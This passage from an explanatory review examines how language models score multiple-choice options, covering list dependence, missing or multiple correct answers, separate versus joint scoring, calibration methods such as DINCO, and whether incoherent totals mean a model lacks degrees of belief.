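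These figures cover only the messages where both labels had a probability of at least 0.05, about a quarter of the total. Part of the shift was consistent in direction: adding a label similar to the wrong one took probability from the wrong label and moved the log-odds towards the right one by about 0.10 on average. Adding a label similar to the right one had no clear average effect.

#### A paraphrase of the wrong answer

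Luce's formula gives an odd result when the new option is a rewording of an old one. Suppose the researcher adds "the ringed planet Saturn" to the list of Jupiter and Saturn, with the same strength as "Saturn". Jupiter's share falls from 0.75 to 0.60, although nothing has made Jupiter less likely to be right. It would make more sense for Jupiter to keep 0.75 and for the two descriptions of Saturn to share the other 0.25.

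Jev came close to doing this. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the right label's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, while Luce's formula predicted about 0.49. The two wordings of the wrong label together got 0.360, and the paraphrase got about a third of that (0.124).

These paraphrases produced the largest shifts in the experiment, 0.43 to 0.52. Those shifts are weak evidence of incoherence, because when a paraphrase takes some of the wrong label's share, the odds of the right label against the original wrong label should rise. The other added labels produced shifts of 0.20 to 0.32, which are harder to justify.

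#### Longer lists

The shifts grew as Rajput and colleagues lengthened the list from 2 options to 255. When they padded the list with unrelated labels, the shift was 0.26 at 4 options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. The shift at 255 options was smaller, 0.80, when they added all the related labels before any unrelated ones. A shift of 1 would turn a probability of 0.70 into 0.46 or 0.86.

Putting up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions in the same call had no measurable effect, so the cause was the list of options rather than the amount of text. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed nearly all of the scores' dependence on the list.

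Another decision model fails in a similar way. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) used the model's odds for pairs of options to predict its probabilities for longer lists, which should work if adding options leaves those odds unchanged. The predicted probability of the right option was off by 9 to 23 percentage points on average.

#### General language models

Decision models are specialised products, so these results may not hold for chat models. Teng and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, two chat models with public weights, after training them further on 9,100 multiple-choice decisions. They read the scores from the letters and added one option from an unrelated question. After they rescaled the original options' scores to sum to one again, about 4 percentage points had moved between those options. The top answer changed to a different original option on about 3% of questions.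 In the same test, Jev's scores moved by 2.9 points, compared with 1.3 when the researchers repeated the question unchanged.

Some of the movement in the two chat models came from the layout. The researchers inserted the new option at a random place in the list, which changed the letter of every option after it. In a harsher test, they tried ten irrelevant options in several places and counted a question if any attempt changed which original option ranked highest. This happened on about 12% of questions, but on only 2–3% when the new option always came last, which kept the original letters the same.

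Rajput and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model without chat training. They put the list in the prompt and read the probability of each option's full name. Adding one option shifted the log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10, more than in Jev. But the test used only cases that were close for Jev, and Qwen chose the right label from a list of two only 55% of the time.

The principle can also fail on opinion questions, which have no right answer. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that removing an unpopular answer from a survey question changed the balance between the others. In its example, a model gives 84% to family being "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing the option "not at all important" changes these figures to 75% and 15%, so the odds between the two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

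These tests agree that list dependence isn't peculiar to decision models. None of them measures its size in a leading proprietary chat model.

### Several right answers in one list

Joint scores can be low for options that are certainly right. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three decision models (Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions) lists of five copies of a right choice. Depending on the task, the choice was a software tool, a passage that supports an answer, or an article of a human rights convention that a state had violated. The copies differed only in their random labels and positions, so an even split would give each a score of 0.20.

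The average gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored copies was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, 37 to 77 for d1 and 51 to 79 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. One list had five copies of a passage about the actress Shirley Temple. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave 0.82 to the first copy and between 0.02 and 0.09 to each of the others. GPT-6 Luna Decisions and d1 usually chose the first copy, whereas the position Jev chose most often varied with the task.

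Because the gap can't be negative, random variation alone would produce one, but it is unlikely to produce one this large. The uneven split does no harm if the user only needs one right choice, because any copy will do. But it means the scores aren't the probabilities that each choice is right, which would all be 1 because every copy was right.

Munot also took lists with several different right choices and removed the one with the highest score. The average score of the next right choice rose from between 0.11 and 0.19 to between 0.53 and 0.71, depending on the model and task. When Jev chose tools, it rose from 0.11 to 0.71. The second tool was just as right before the removal, but a user who accepted only scores above 0.5 would usually have rejected it then and accepted it afterwards.

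Munot didn't test chat models that answer in text, so the size of these gaps in chat models is unknown. But for any model, if five options are right and the scores must sum to one, the average score of the right options can't exceed 0.20.

### When no option is right

A joint total of one also hides the possibility that every option is wrong. In the earlier example with Mars in place of Jupiter, Saturn's 0.4 would become 1, because joint scores leave no probability for unlisted answers.

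Munot tested decision models on lists with no right choice. Jev and d1 answered every list, and their highest score per list averaged 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and task. Most lists had ten options, so an even split would have given each 0.10. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused many lists of random wrong choices, but its highest scores were similar when it answered. A high score can be reasonable if it means only that one option is much better than the rest, as Saturn is in the Mars example. But it misleads a user who takes it as the probability that the option is right.

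Adding "none of the above" makes the list exhaustive, and the model can then put its remaining probability there. When Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022, it harmed both accuracy and calibration. Even their largest model chose the new option too rarely, and including up to 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help.

Current decision models use the "none of the above" option well when the other options are obviously wrong. In Munot's test, they chose it on 93% to 100% of lists made up of random wrong choices. But they chose it only 7% to 37% of the time on court cases in which the state had violated none of the ten listed articles.

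General language models also still have difficulty telling when none of the listed answers is right. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the right answers from questions about long passages and offered a "none" option. Eleven models, answering with little or no prior reasoning, chose a wrong answer 10% to 56% of the time. They also chose "none" on 9% to 27% of the questions whose right answer was still there, so the option caused new errors as well as preventing some.

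Written reasoning and warnings don't solve the problem. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from ten-option mathematics questions. They had nine models reason in writing, told them to abstain if no option was valid, and announced a penalty for wrong choices. The models still chose an invalid option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases, including 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Ignorance explains only part of this, because the rate was still 8.6% to 45.5% on questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run with the right option present.

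Those two experiments recorded choices rather than probabilities. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) measured probabilities in six models that answer questions about videos. The models' confidence in their chosen option hardly fell when the right answer was missing, and they usually gave "none of the above" a probability near zero. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a similar bias in a small text model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was right only 3.2% of the time when the answer was "none of the above".

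A joint score is therefore a share, which shows only how an option compares with the others on the list. A separate score is meant to be read without reference to the other options. A model that correctly identifies Jupiter as the planet with the shortest day can give Mars, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune scores near zero in four separate queries, and the low total correctly indicates that the answer is not among them.

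## Which way of scoring gives better answers and better confidence?

Showing a model all the options in one prompt usually produces at least as many right answers as scoring each option alone, and it takes fewer queries. For confidence, dividing separate scores by their total gave better calibration in five of six models than asking for a list of guesses with probabilities, although the undivided scores did no better than the list overall. The best format for picking an answer can differ from the best format for confidence because picking depends only on which score is highest, while confidence also depends on how large the scores are.

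### Picking an option

Hanna and Feng compared the formats on 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge. In the direct format, the model saw all the options and had to reply with only a letter. In the separate format, the model scored each option alone from 0 to 100, and the option with the highest score counted as its answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right.

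| Model | MMLU, listed | MMLU, separate | ARC, listed | ARC, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 82.5 | 95.8 | 93.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 67.5 | 89.4 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 71.5 |

Separate scoring did better in three of the eight comparisons, by at most 1.4 percentage points, and worse in the other five, by up to 6.8 points. The three gains are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, about two points on MMLU. Claude's gain on MMLU may also come from formatting, because 35 of its replies in the direct format contained no usable answer and counted as wrong. It got 87.2% of the remaining questions right, although those may have been easier than average.

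Some of the losses come from options such as "all of the above". On the 78 MMLU questions that have one, separate scoring was 12 to 23 points less accurate than the direct format. Without those questions, separate scoring's advantage on MMLU would grow from 0.7 to about 2.4 points for GPT-4.1 mini and from 1.4 to about 3.2 for Claude. The two smaller models would still do worse with separate scoring, by about 5.8 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama.

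#### Ties

Written scores are coarse, so two options often tie for the highest. At least 99% of the scores from GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen and Llama were multiples of 5, and about 91% of Llama's were multiples of 10. Claude used finer scores and had the fewest ties.

Hanna and Feng broke ties with a fixed rule unrelated to the content of the options. This rule decided whether the model's answer counted as correct on 4.9% of MMLU questions for Claude, 12.7% for GPT-4.1 mini, 18.8% for Qwen and 21.2% for Llama. Depending on how the ties were broken, Qwen's accuracy could have been anywhere from 59.6% to 78.3%, and Llama's from 47.0% to 68.3%.

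Bad luck with ties can't explain all of Qwen's loss. The right option won about 43% of Qwen's decisive ties and would have had to win 79% to match the direct format. For Llama, the right option won 42% and needed 57%, which is closer to what chance could produce. In about two thirds of each model's errors, a wrong option scored strictly higher than the right one.

#### Order of the options

The clearest advantage of showing one option alone is that option order can't affect the answer. Hanna and Feng measured the effect of order by rotating the listed options and finding the share of questions on which the model's choice changed at least once. On MMLU, this flip rate was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude, 31% for Qwen and 55% for Llama. On ARC-Challenge, it was between 6% and 30%. Some of these changes may be random, because hosted models can give different answers to identical prompts.

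Removing order effects doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. In another of their formats, the model answered without seeing the options, and a program then chose the option most similar to the model's answer. The choice never changed with the order of the options, but accuracy on MMLU was only 37% to 47%.

A researcher can also use four queries to ask the direct question once for each rotation of the list and take a majority vote. Scoring four options separately takes the same number of queries, but the vote was more accurate in six of the eight comparisons. Rotating the original list can't change the vote, because the method uses the same four prompts wherever the rotation starts. Asking the model to reason briefly before giving a letter took only one query and beat separate scoring in seven of the eight comparisons. But Hanna and Feng didn't test separate scoring with reasoning,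 which might have improved it too.

#### Longer lists

Rajput and colleagues ran a similar comparison with finer scores on Jev, the commercial decision model. They asked an independent yes-or-no question about each possible label for a customer's message and chose the label with the highest probability of "yes". These scores barely depended on the list of labels, but the choices were 8.7 percentage points less accurate than when Jev chose from the full list.

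Ties don't explain why separate scoring was less accurate than the list. They occurred in only 3.9% of calls, and even with every tie counted as a success, separate scoring was right 78.5% of the time, against 85.4% for the list. The gap was wider with 128 options, at 69.3% against 84.9%.

Separate scoring is more likely to fail on a long list, because a single overrated wrong option can outscore the right one. If each wrong option independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the right option would win 97% of the time among four options but only 28% among 128. Real errors aren't independent, and Jev's accuracy fell much less than that. When Jev is given the whole list, it can adjust for close rivals.

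A second model in the same study, Kev-4B, scores every option independently before converting the scores to shares. With two options, on cases that were close for Jev, Kev was right 74.7% of the time and Jev 72.9%. With 255 options, including all the related labels, Kev fell to 59.2% and Jev to 67.8%. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one within Jev.

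#### Questions with several right choices

Separate scores should have an advantage when several choices are right, because the right choices don't have to share a total of one. Munot tested this by giving three decision models the same choices as a list and as separate yes-or-no questions. The models still ranked the choices better when given a list. They scored every right choice above every wrong one 52% to 85% of the time with lists and 42% to 76% of the time with yes-or-no questions, depending on the model and task.

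Munot also looked for the single cutoff that most often accepted all the right choices and rejected all the wrong ones. With the best cutoff for each format, the list did better in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The exception was Liquid AI's d1 on human rights cases, where it found the exact set 54% of the time with separate questions and 48% with the list.

However, the best cutoffs for the lists were between 0.02 and 0.08, and a user would need labelled examples to find them. Because the scores in a list must sum to one, an ordinary cutoff just above 0.5 can never accept two choices. With a cutoff of 0.5, the yes-or-no questions gave the exact set on 7% to 49% of examples, so they may still be more useful to someone without labelled examples.

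The yes-or-no questions may also have been harder to interpret. In one example, the task is to say which of two tennis players is older, and each of two passages gives one player's date of birth. When Munot asked Jev whether each passage "supports the answer", the probabilities of "yes" were 0.31 and 0.14. They rose to 0.63 and 0.52 when Munot asked whether the passage had information that answers part of the question. Neither passage is enough alone, so a model that sees only one could reasonably answer "no" to the first wording.

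### How much of the list's advantage is knowledge?

A list of answers can help a model choose one that it couldn't have produced on its own. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, using hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. They tested Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and compared the results with those from a program that checked the model's freely written answers.

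In the separate format, the model passed a question only if it judged the right option true and every wrong option false. This is stricter than choosing the highest score, because accepting two incompatible options counts as a failure. The model passed about 50% of the questions, close to the 52% it solved when it wrote its own answers. It scored much higher in the ordinary multiple-choice format.

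The separate judgments still often disagreed with the written answers about which questions the model could solve. Chandak and colleagues measured this agreement using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Separate judgments scored 0.43 and ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26. In the multiple-choice format, 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right from the list but wrong when it wrote its own answer. Another form of separate scoring, which picks the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability after the question, scored only 0.07.

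The options can also reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among MMLU options without seeing the question, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that sees the question may not use the same clues, but they are available whenever the prompt lists all the options. Showing the options one at a time hides most of these clues.

This makes separate judgments a somewhat better test of what a model can answer unaided, but not a better way to pick an option. Someone who needs the best of four options loses nothing if the model finds it by comparing them. Hanna and Feng raise the same possible drawback of showing options alone, based partly on earlier tests by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024).

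#### When taking options apart helps

Separate scoring can greatly improve accuracy when the options are complicated. In *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) studied options that join two answers with "and", "or" or "neither/nor". If the question asks what to write with on a whiteboard, for example, "a marker and a dry-erase pen" is right and "a marker and chalk" is wrong.

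Their method tests each simple answer separately and never shows the model a joined option. For each simple answer, such as "chalk", the prompt gives two statements, one saying that the answer fits the question and one saying that it doesn't, and the model chooses between them. The researchers turn the probabilities of the two choices into a score. An optimisation program then finds the best-supported way to label the simple answers true or false so that exactly one joined option is right.

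With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy from 48% to 76% on questions about everyday knowledge and from 48% to 72% on reading questions, compared with the best direct prompt on each. Most of the gain came from the "or" and "neither/nor" questions and from questions that mixed the three types. On the everyday "neither/nor" questions, accuracy rose from about 14% to 75%. Accuracy changed little on questions where every option used "and".

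The method averages 5.61 queries per question instead of one. Unlike plain separate scoring, its program enforces the rule that exactly one option is right. When Junias and Pacheco combined the same scores for each option independently, the results were 2.5 to 3.6 points worse, partly because this often left no single valid option. The method's success suggests handling "all of the above" by scoring the other options separately and then working out whether they are all true, though Hanna and Feng didn't test that.

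### Which scores give better confidence?

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compare confidence in the two formats most directly. For the separate scores, they asked about the model's main answer alone and used P(True). They then weighted the distractors' scores for overlap and divided the main answer's score by the total for the answer and its distractors. For the joint scores, they asked in one prompt for ten guesses and a written probability for each.

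For each method, the table gives the ECE (lower is better) and then the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones (higher is better). The first four models answered questions from TriviaQA and the last two from SimpleQA.

| Model | Separate, undivided | Separate, divided by total | Ten guesses in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.341 / 0.604 |
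| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.538 / 0.596 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.146 / 0.678 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.254 / 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.338 / 0.632 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.535 / 0.566 |

Without the division, neither format is consistently better calibrated. ECE was lower with the joint prompt for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1, and lower with separate scores for the other three models. The separate scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better for every model except Gemma.

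Dividing by the total improved both measures for all six models. The divided scores also had a lower ECE than the joint prompt for every model except Llama (0.168 against 0.146). But Llama's joint scores separated right answers from wrong ones much less well, with an AUROC of 0.678 against 0.845 for the divided scores. Llama's Brier score, which reflects both kinds of error, was also better for the divided scores (0.192 against 0.228).

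These comparisons change two things, because the separate scores come from token probabilities and the joint scores are numbers the model writes. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini without token probabilities. They kept the candidates from the ten-guess prompt, discarded its probabilities and asked the model to write a new probability for each candidate in its own query. They then divided each new score by the total. Compared with the joint prompt, this improved GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.338 to 0.213 but slightly lowered its AUROC, from 0.632 to 0.607. Gemini improved on both measures, with ECE falling from 0.535 to 0.208 and AUROC rising from 0.566 to 0.595.

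The better calibration therefore doesn't depend on token probabilities, but much of the advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones does. These four AUROC values are all low, so neither kind of written score helps much in deciding which answers to check.

#### Adding sampling frequencies

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's full method, DINCO, averages the divided score with the fraction of samples in which the model gives the same answer. With five distractors and five samples, its ECE was between 0.044 and 0.177, and lower than the joint prompt's for all six models. DINCO usually had a lower ECE than division alone, but for the smallest Qwen3 model the ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.177. On TriviaQA with Qwen3 8B, sampling frequencies alone performed worse than DINCO even with 100 samples.

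DINCO doesn't work for every model. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* reports a test of it on four small models and a different mix of questions. For three of the models, DINCO had a lower ECE than written confidence. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, its ECE was higher, at 0.408 compared with 0.256 for written confidence.

Calibration figures for decision models are harder to compare across formats. Munot found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 to 0.14 for lists with one right choice and 0.03 to 0.09 for separate yes-or-no questions. The list figures cover only the top choice, while the yes-or-no figures cover every choice, including many wrong ones that were easy to reject. Leaving out scores below 0.1 raised the yes-or-no ECE to between 0.08 and 0.18.

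### What dividing by the total can and can't do

Dividing all the scores for a question by their total leaves their order unchanged, so it can't change which option wins or break the ties that Hanna and Feng found. If two options both score 1.00 and the total is 2.5, each becomes 0.40.

Dividing each score by the total for its question can change how answers to different questions compare. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question a score of 1.0 and its answer to another 0.9. If the totals for the two questions are 5 and 1, the divided scores are 0.2 and 0.9, so the second answer now ranks higher. Someone with time to check only one of the two answers would now check the first.

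Dividing by the totals raised GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.644 to 0.729, which shows that this reordering is useful. Undivided scores are usually too high, so almost any method that lowers them should reduce the ECE. But lowering every score by the same factor would keep the answers in the same order and leave the AUROC unchanged. The totals must therefore contain information about which answers are right that the main answers' scores don't.

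When the total includes the scores for all the options, dividing each score by it also removes the part of the expected calibration error (ECE) that comes from the scores summing to more than one, though individual scores can still be wrong.

#### When division misleads

Dividing each score by the total can mislead when the candidates aren't both mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the right one is missing. Division lowers the scores to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which is closer to the truth, but their sum of one still implies that one of the three is right. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's rule of never dividing by less than one helps only when the original scores sum to less than one. Scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would stay as they are, which correctly leaves room for another answer.

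Dividing each score by the total makes the scores too low when several answers are right. If acetaminophen and ibuprofen each score 0.9 as headache remedies, division lowers both to 0.5. If competing answers are missing, the total is too small and the main answer's score stays too high.

Researchers also divide by the total when they want a probability for an event in the world. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, used language models to fill in the tables of a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. One entry might be the probability that a smoker develops lung cancer. In one format, they asked about each possible state in a separate query and divided the answers by their sum, which preserves the proportions between them. In the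 other, they asked for the whole distribution in a single query. This takes fewer queries when there are many states, but they point out that the first numbers a model writes can influence the later ones.

#### Training a model on corrected scores

Computing a total for every answer takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried training models to state the corrected confidence directly. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (April 2026) uses P(True) as the training target, corrected by the exponential formula instead of by dividing by the total. When a model's stated confidence is far enough from this target, the method adjusts a small set of added weights to bring it closer, without needing anyone to mark the answers right or wrong.

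For Llama 3.2 3B, the correction lowered the ECE of P(True) from 0.161 to 0.065 over 2,000 questions. Training lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.170 to 0.050. It also raised the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, from 0.510 to 0.587, but the corrected scores had a higher AUROC of 0.694. For the other three models, training lowered the AUROC.

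The exponential formula also limits how confident the target can be. With four options and the setting used for this Llama model ($\tau = 0.7$), an answer that scores 1 while its rivals all score 0 gets

$$\frac{e^{1/0.7}}{e^{1/0.7} + 3} \approx 0.58$$

Dividing by the total would have given it 1. A cap like this reduces overconfidence, but it keeps the target too low for answers the model consistently gets right. The correction also isn't reliable for every model. For Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the corrected scores were worse than the model's stated confidence at every setting tested.

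Training reduces the amount of computation needed. Calculating the corrected score takes about six times as much computation per question as asking for stated confidence. The trained models needed 1.8 to 4.6 times as much, including the computation used for training.

### The formats compared

The number of queries in this table is for one question with $n$ options. Open questions also require queries to generate the candidates.

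| Format | Accuracy of the pick | Calibration | Effect of option order | Dependence on the list | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option shown alone | Lower than a list in most tests; ties are common with written scores | Often overconfident | None | None | $n$ |
| One option shown alone, divided by total | Same pick as without division | Better than undivided scores in all six models tested | None | Through the total | $n$ |
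| All options shown, one judged | No direct comparison | Overconfident on MMLU, with average totals of 1.35 to 3.15 | Possible | Possible | $n$ |
| One choice among lettered options | Usually equal or better than separate scoring | Varies; a total of one is no evidence of calibration | Choice changed on 6% to 55% of questions | Yes | 1, or $n$ with rotation and voting |
| Written list of probabilities | No direct comparison | Worse than divided separate scores in five of six models | Earlier numbers can affect later ones | Yes | 1 |

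## Does a total above one show that the model has no degrees of belief?

A total above one does not show that the model lacks degrees of belief. A degree of belief, or credence, is how strongly someone believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores that total more than one break the rules that credences ought to follow, but people break those rules too, and they still have credences. The excess could also come from the way the researcher asks the question, information in the question, or a score that measures something other than a degree of belief.

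### Two arguments for coherence

Suppose an agent treats each planet's score as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if that planet is the right answer and nothing otherwise. Buying all four tickets costs 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.60. Exactly one ticket pays out, so whichever planet is right, the agent loses 1.60, the amount by which the scores' total exceeds 1.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of prices allows no Dutch book exactly when some probability measure fits all of them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that anyone can therefore test a model's probabilities for coherence without knowing which events happened.

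The argument assumes that the agent would take either side of a bet at a price equal to its credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives several objections: the agent can refuse to bet, it may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit it, and an opponent who took the other side of the same bets would give it a sure gain. De Finetti and Frank Ramsey, to whom the argument goes back, both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. The four tickets together are worth exactly 1, but the agent prices them at 2.60 in total. A language model could be inconsistent in this way even if it never bets.

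The other classical argument is about accuracy. Subtracting 0.4 from each planet score gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to one. This lowers the total squared error by 0.64 whichever planet is right. The error falls from 1.00 to 0.36 if the answer is Jupiter, from 1.40 to 0.76 if it is Saturn, and from 1.80 to 1.16 if it is Uranus or Neptune.

To see why, let $e$ be the excess, $k$ the number of options, and $v_i$ equal to 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Subtracting $e/k$ from every score $s_i$ lowers the total squared error by

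$$\sum_i (s_i - v_i)^2 - \sum_i \Big(s_i - \frac{e}{k} - v_i\Big)^2 = \frac{2e}{k}\sum_i (s_i - v_i) - \frac{e^2}{k} = \frac{e^2}{k}$$

The last step holds because the scores sum to $1 + e$ and the $v_i$ sum to 1, so the two sums differ by $e$ whichever option is right. For the planets, the gain is 1.6²/4 = 0.64.

This works only if every score is at least $e/k$, because any smaller score would turn negative. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 fail this condition, and the nearest coherent scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that, even in such cases, moving to the nearest coherent scores lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved, whichever option is right. In this example, the error falls by 0.5 if one of the first two options is right and by 1.5 otherwise.

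Dividing the scores by their total doesn't offer the same guarantee. Suppose two options score 1 and 0.2, and the first is right. The squared error is 0.04. Dividing both scores by 1.2 raises it to about 0.056, while subtracting 0.1 from each lowers it to 0.02.

The accuracy argument holds for every proper scoring rule, not just squared error. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting their real probabilities. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes a theorem by Predd and colleagues that covers all such rules. For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens.

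But the best replacement depends on the rule. Under the logarithmic rule, we find it by lowering every option's log-odds by the same amount, as in the correction for a constant lean towards "yes". Jupiter then gets 0.54 instead of 0.50. So the argument proves that some coherent scores would be better, but it doesn't identify the model's real credences.

### Measuring the guaranteed loss

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. They show that this measure equals the smallest limit we can put on the change to each probability and still make the whole set coherent. For the planet scores, both are 0.4.

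Across the 15 models that made stock forecasts, this measure varied about a hundredfold, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so random variation between runs explains little of its remaining incoherence. Its incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days. The incoherence nearly disappeared when the model gave all 14 probabilities in response to a single query, although a model can make such answers coherent by arithmetic.

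Andrews and Sarkar caution that they measure the coherence of responses, which may not correspond to a model's beliefs.

### Does a language model have credences?

The betting and accuracy arguments count against the planet scores only if a language model has credences and the scores measure them. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) define a model's credence much like P(True), except that they count every way of agreeing or disagreeing, whereas P(True) counts one word for each. They deliberately leave coherence out of the definition. Under this definition, a model that tends to agree with both a claim and its negation still has credences, though irrational ones, so no total could show that a model lacks them.

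Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model ought to be coherent depends on its training. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas the internal states of a purely pre-trained model are judged by how well they help predict text. Because that text is full of contradictions, a model that captures it faithfully need not be coherent. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard instead. The accuracy argument, which the philosopher James Joyce put in general form in 1998, then applies to the model as it does to people. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a possible gap, since human raters reward what they believe to be true rather than what is true.

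On MMLU, post-training raised the P(True) totals, so the models with the stronger obligation to be coherent were less coherent. This doesn't refute the argument, because a norm can apply to someone who breaks it. Hofweber and colleagues also warn that incoherence is hard to interpret, since it may mean that a model is irrational or that it has accurately learned contradictory text. To tell which, researchers would need to control how coherent the training text is.

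Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that researchers are measuring degrees of belief, or credences, at all. They take credences to be real mental states that help explain behavior, and they find it inconclusive whether language models have them. Researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict, with some success, whether a statement is true, but that activity need not be a belief or come in degrees.

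They also argue that a ratio of "yes" to "yes" plus "no" can't be a credence, because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express attitudes, and because it changes when the researcher rephrases the question. Leaving out those replies may matter little in practice, since they usually get only a small share of the probability, but the sensitivity to phrasing is harder to dismiss.

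Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for degrees of belief through behavior. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for three probability judgments and 13 decisions, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. They then tested whether they could use a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, to predict the decisions from the judgments and vice versa.

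For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and a single written probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable, and their choices changed when the researchers reworded the same decision as a bet.

This is evidence that capable models have something that works like a degree of belief, though Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant all their results and still deny that it is belief. Each case had only one yes-or-no unknown, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hidden numbers for competing answers would sum to one.

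Hess and Levine connect belief more closely to coherence. They suggest that if several measurements of a model's internal state nearly fit one probability distribution, we might say that the model has beliefs about the claims. If the measurements conflict badly, the model may have no such beliefs, or the measurements may have missed them. So even on this view, a total above one doesn't show that the model has no degrees of belief.

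### Four ways to read the excess

#### The credences are incoherent

The simplest reading is that the model believes each of several incompatible answers to a high degree. For P(True), this follows almost directly from Hofweber and colleagues' definition. This reading would gain support if the total stayed above one across many wordings of the question and the model also acted on the high scores, for example by paying 0.65 for the Saturn ticket.

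The strongest objection is that the scores change with things that shouldn't affect a belief. For example, stray asterisks sharply raised Qwen3-8B's score for one claim about a film role. Either the asterisks changed the model's degree of belief, or at least one of the two scores doesn't measure it.

#### The question distorts coherent credences

The model might have coherent degrees of belief that the question fails to measure. Matta, Naphade and Zou argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a total above one shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the scores don't reflect them faithfully, or both. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's factor $\beta$ is one proposal for how the scores could misrepresent the beliefs.

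Matta and colleagues suggest testing the second hypothesis separately. A faithful score should stay the same when the researcher rewords the question or the answer. If a score passes both tests and the totals are still wrong, the problem is in the model's beliefs. P(True) and stated probabilities failed the answer-rewording test, giving very different scores to answers with the same meaning. They changed little when the researchers reworded the question, but Matta and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since scores that are nearly always close to one have little room to differ.

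Sampling frequencies give every wording of an answer the same score and always sum to one, but they broke another rule. Matta and colleagues compared two-step questions with simpler versions that supplied the answer to the first step. For example, a two-step question might ask where a film's director was born, and the simpler version would name the director. Anyone who gets the two-step question right must also get the simpler version right, so confidence in the simpler version should be at least as high. It was lower 31% of the time. The fault could again be in either the beliefs or the measure, because sampling frequencies also changed when the researchers reworded the question.

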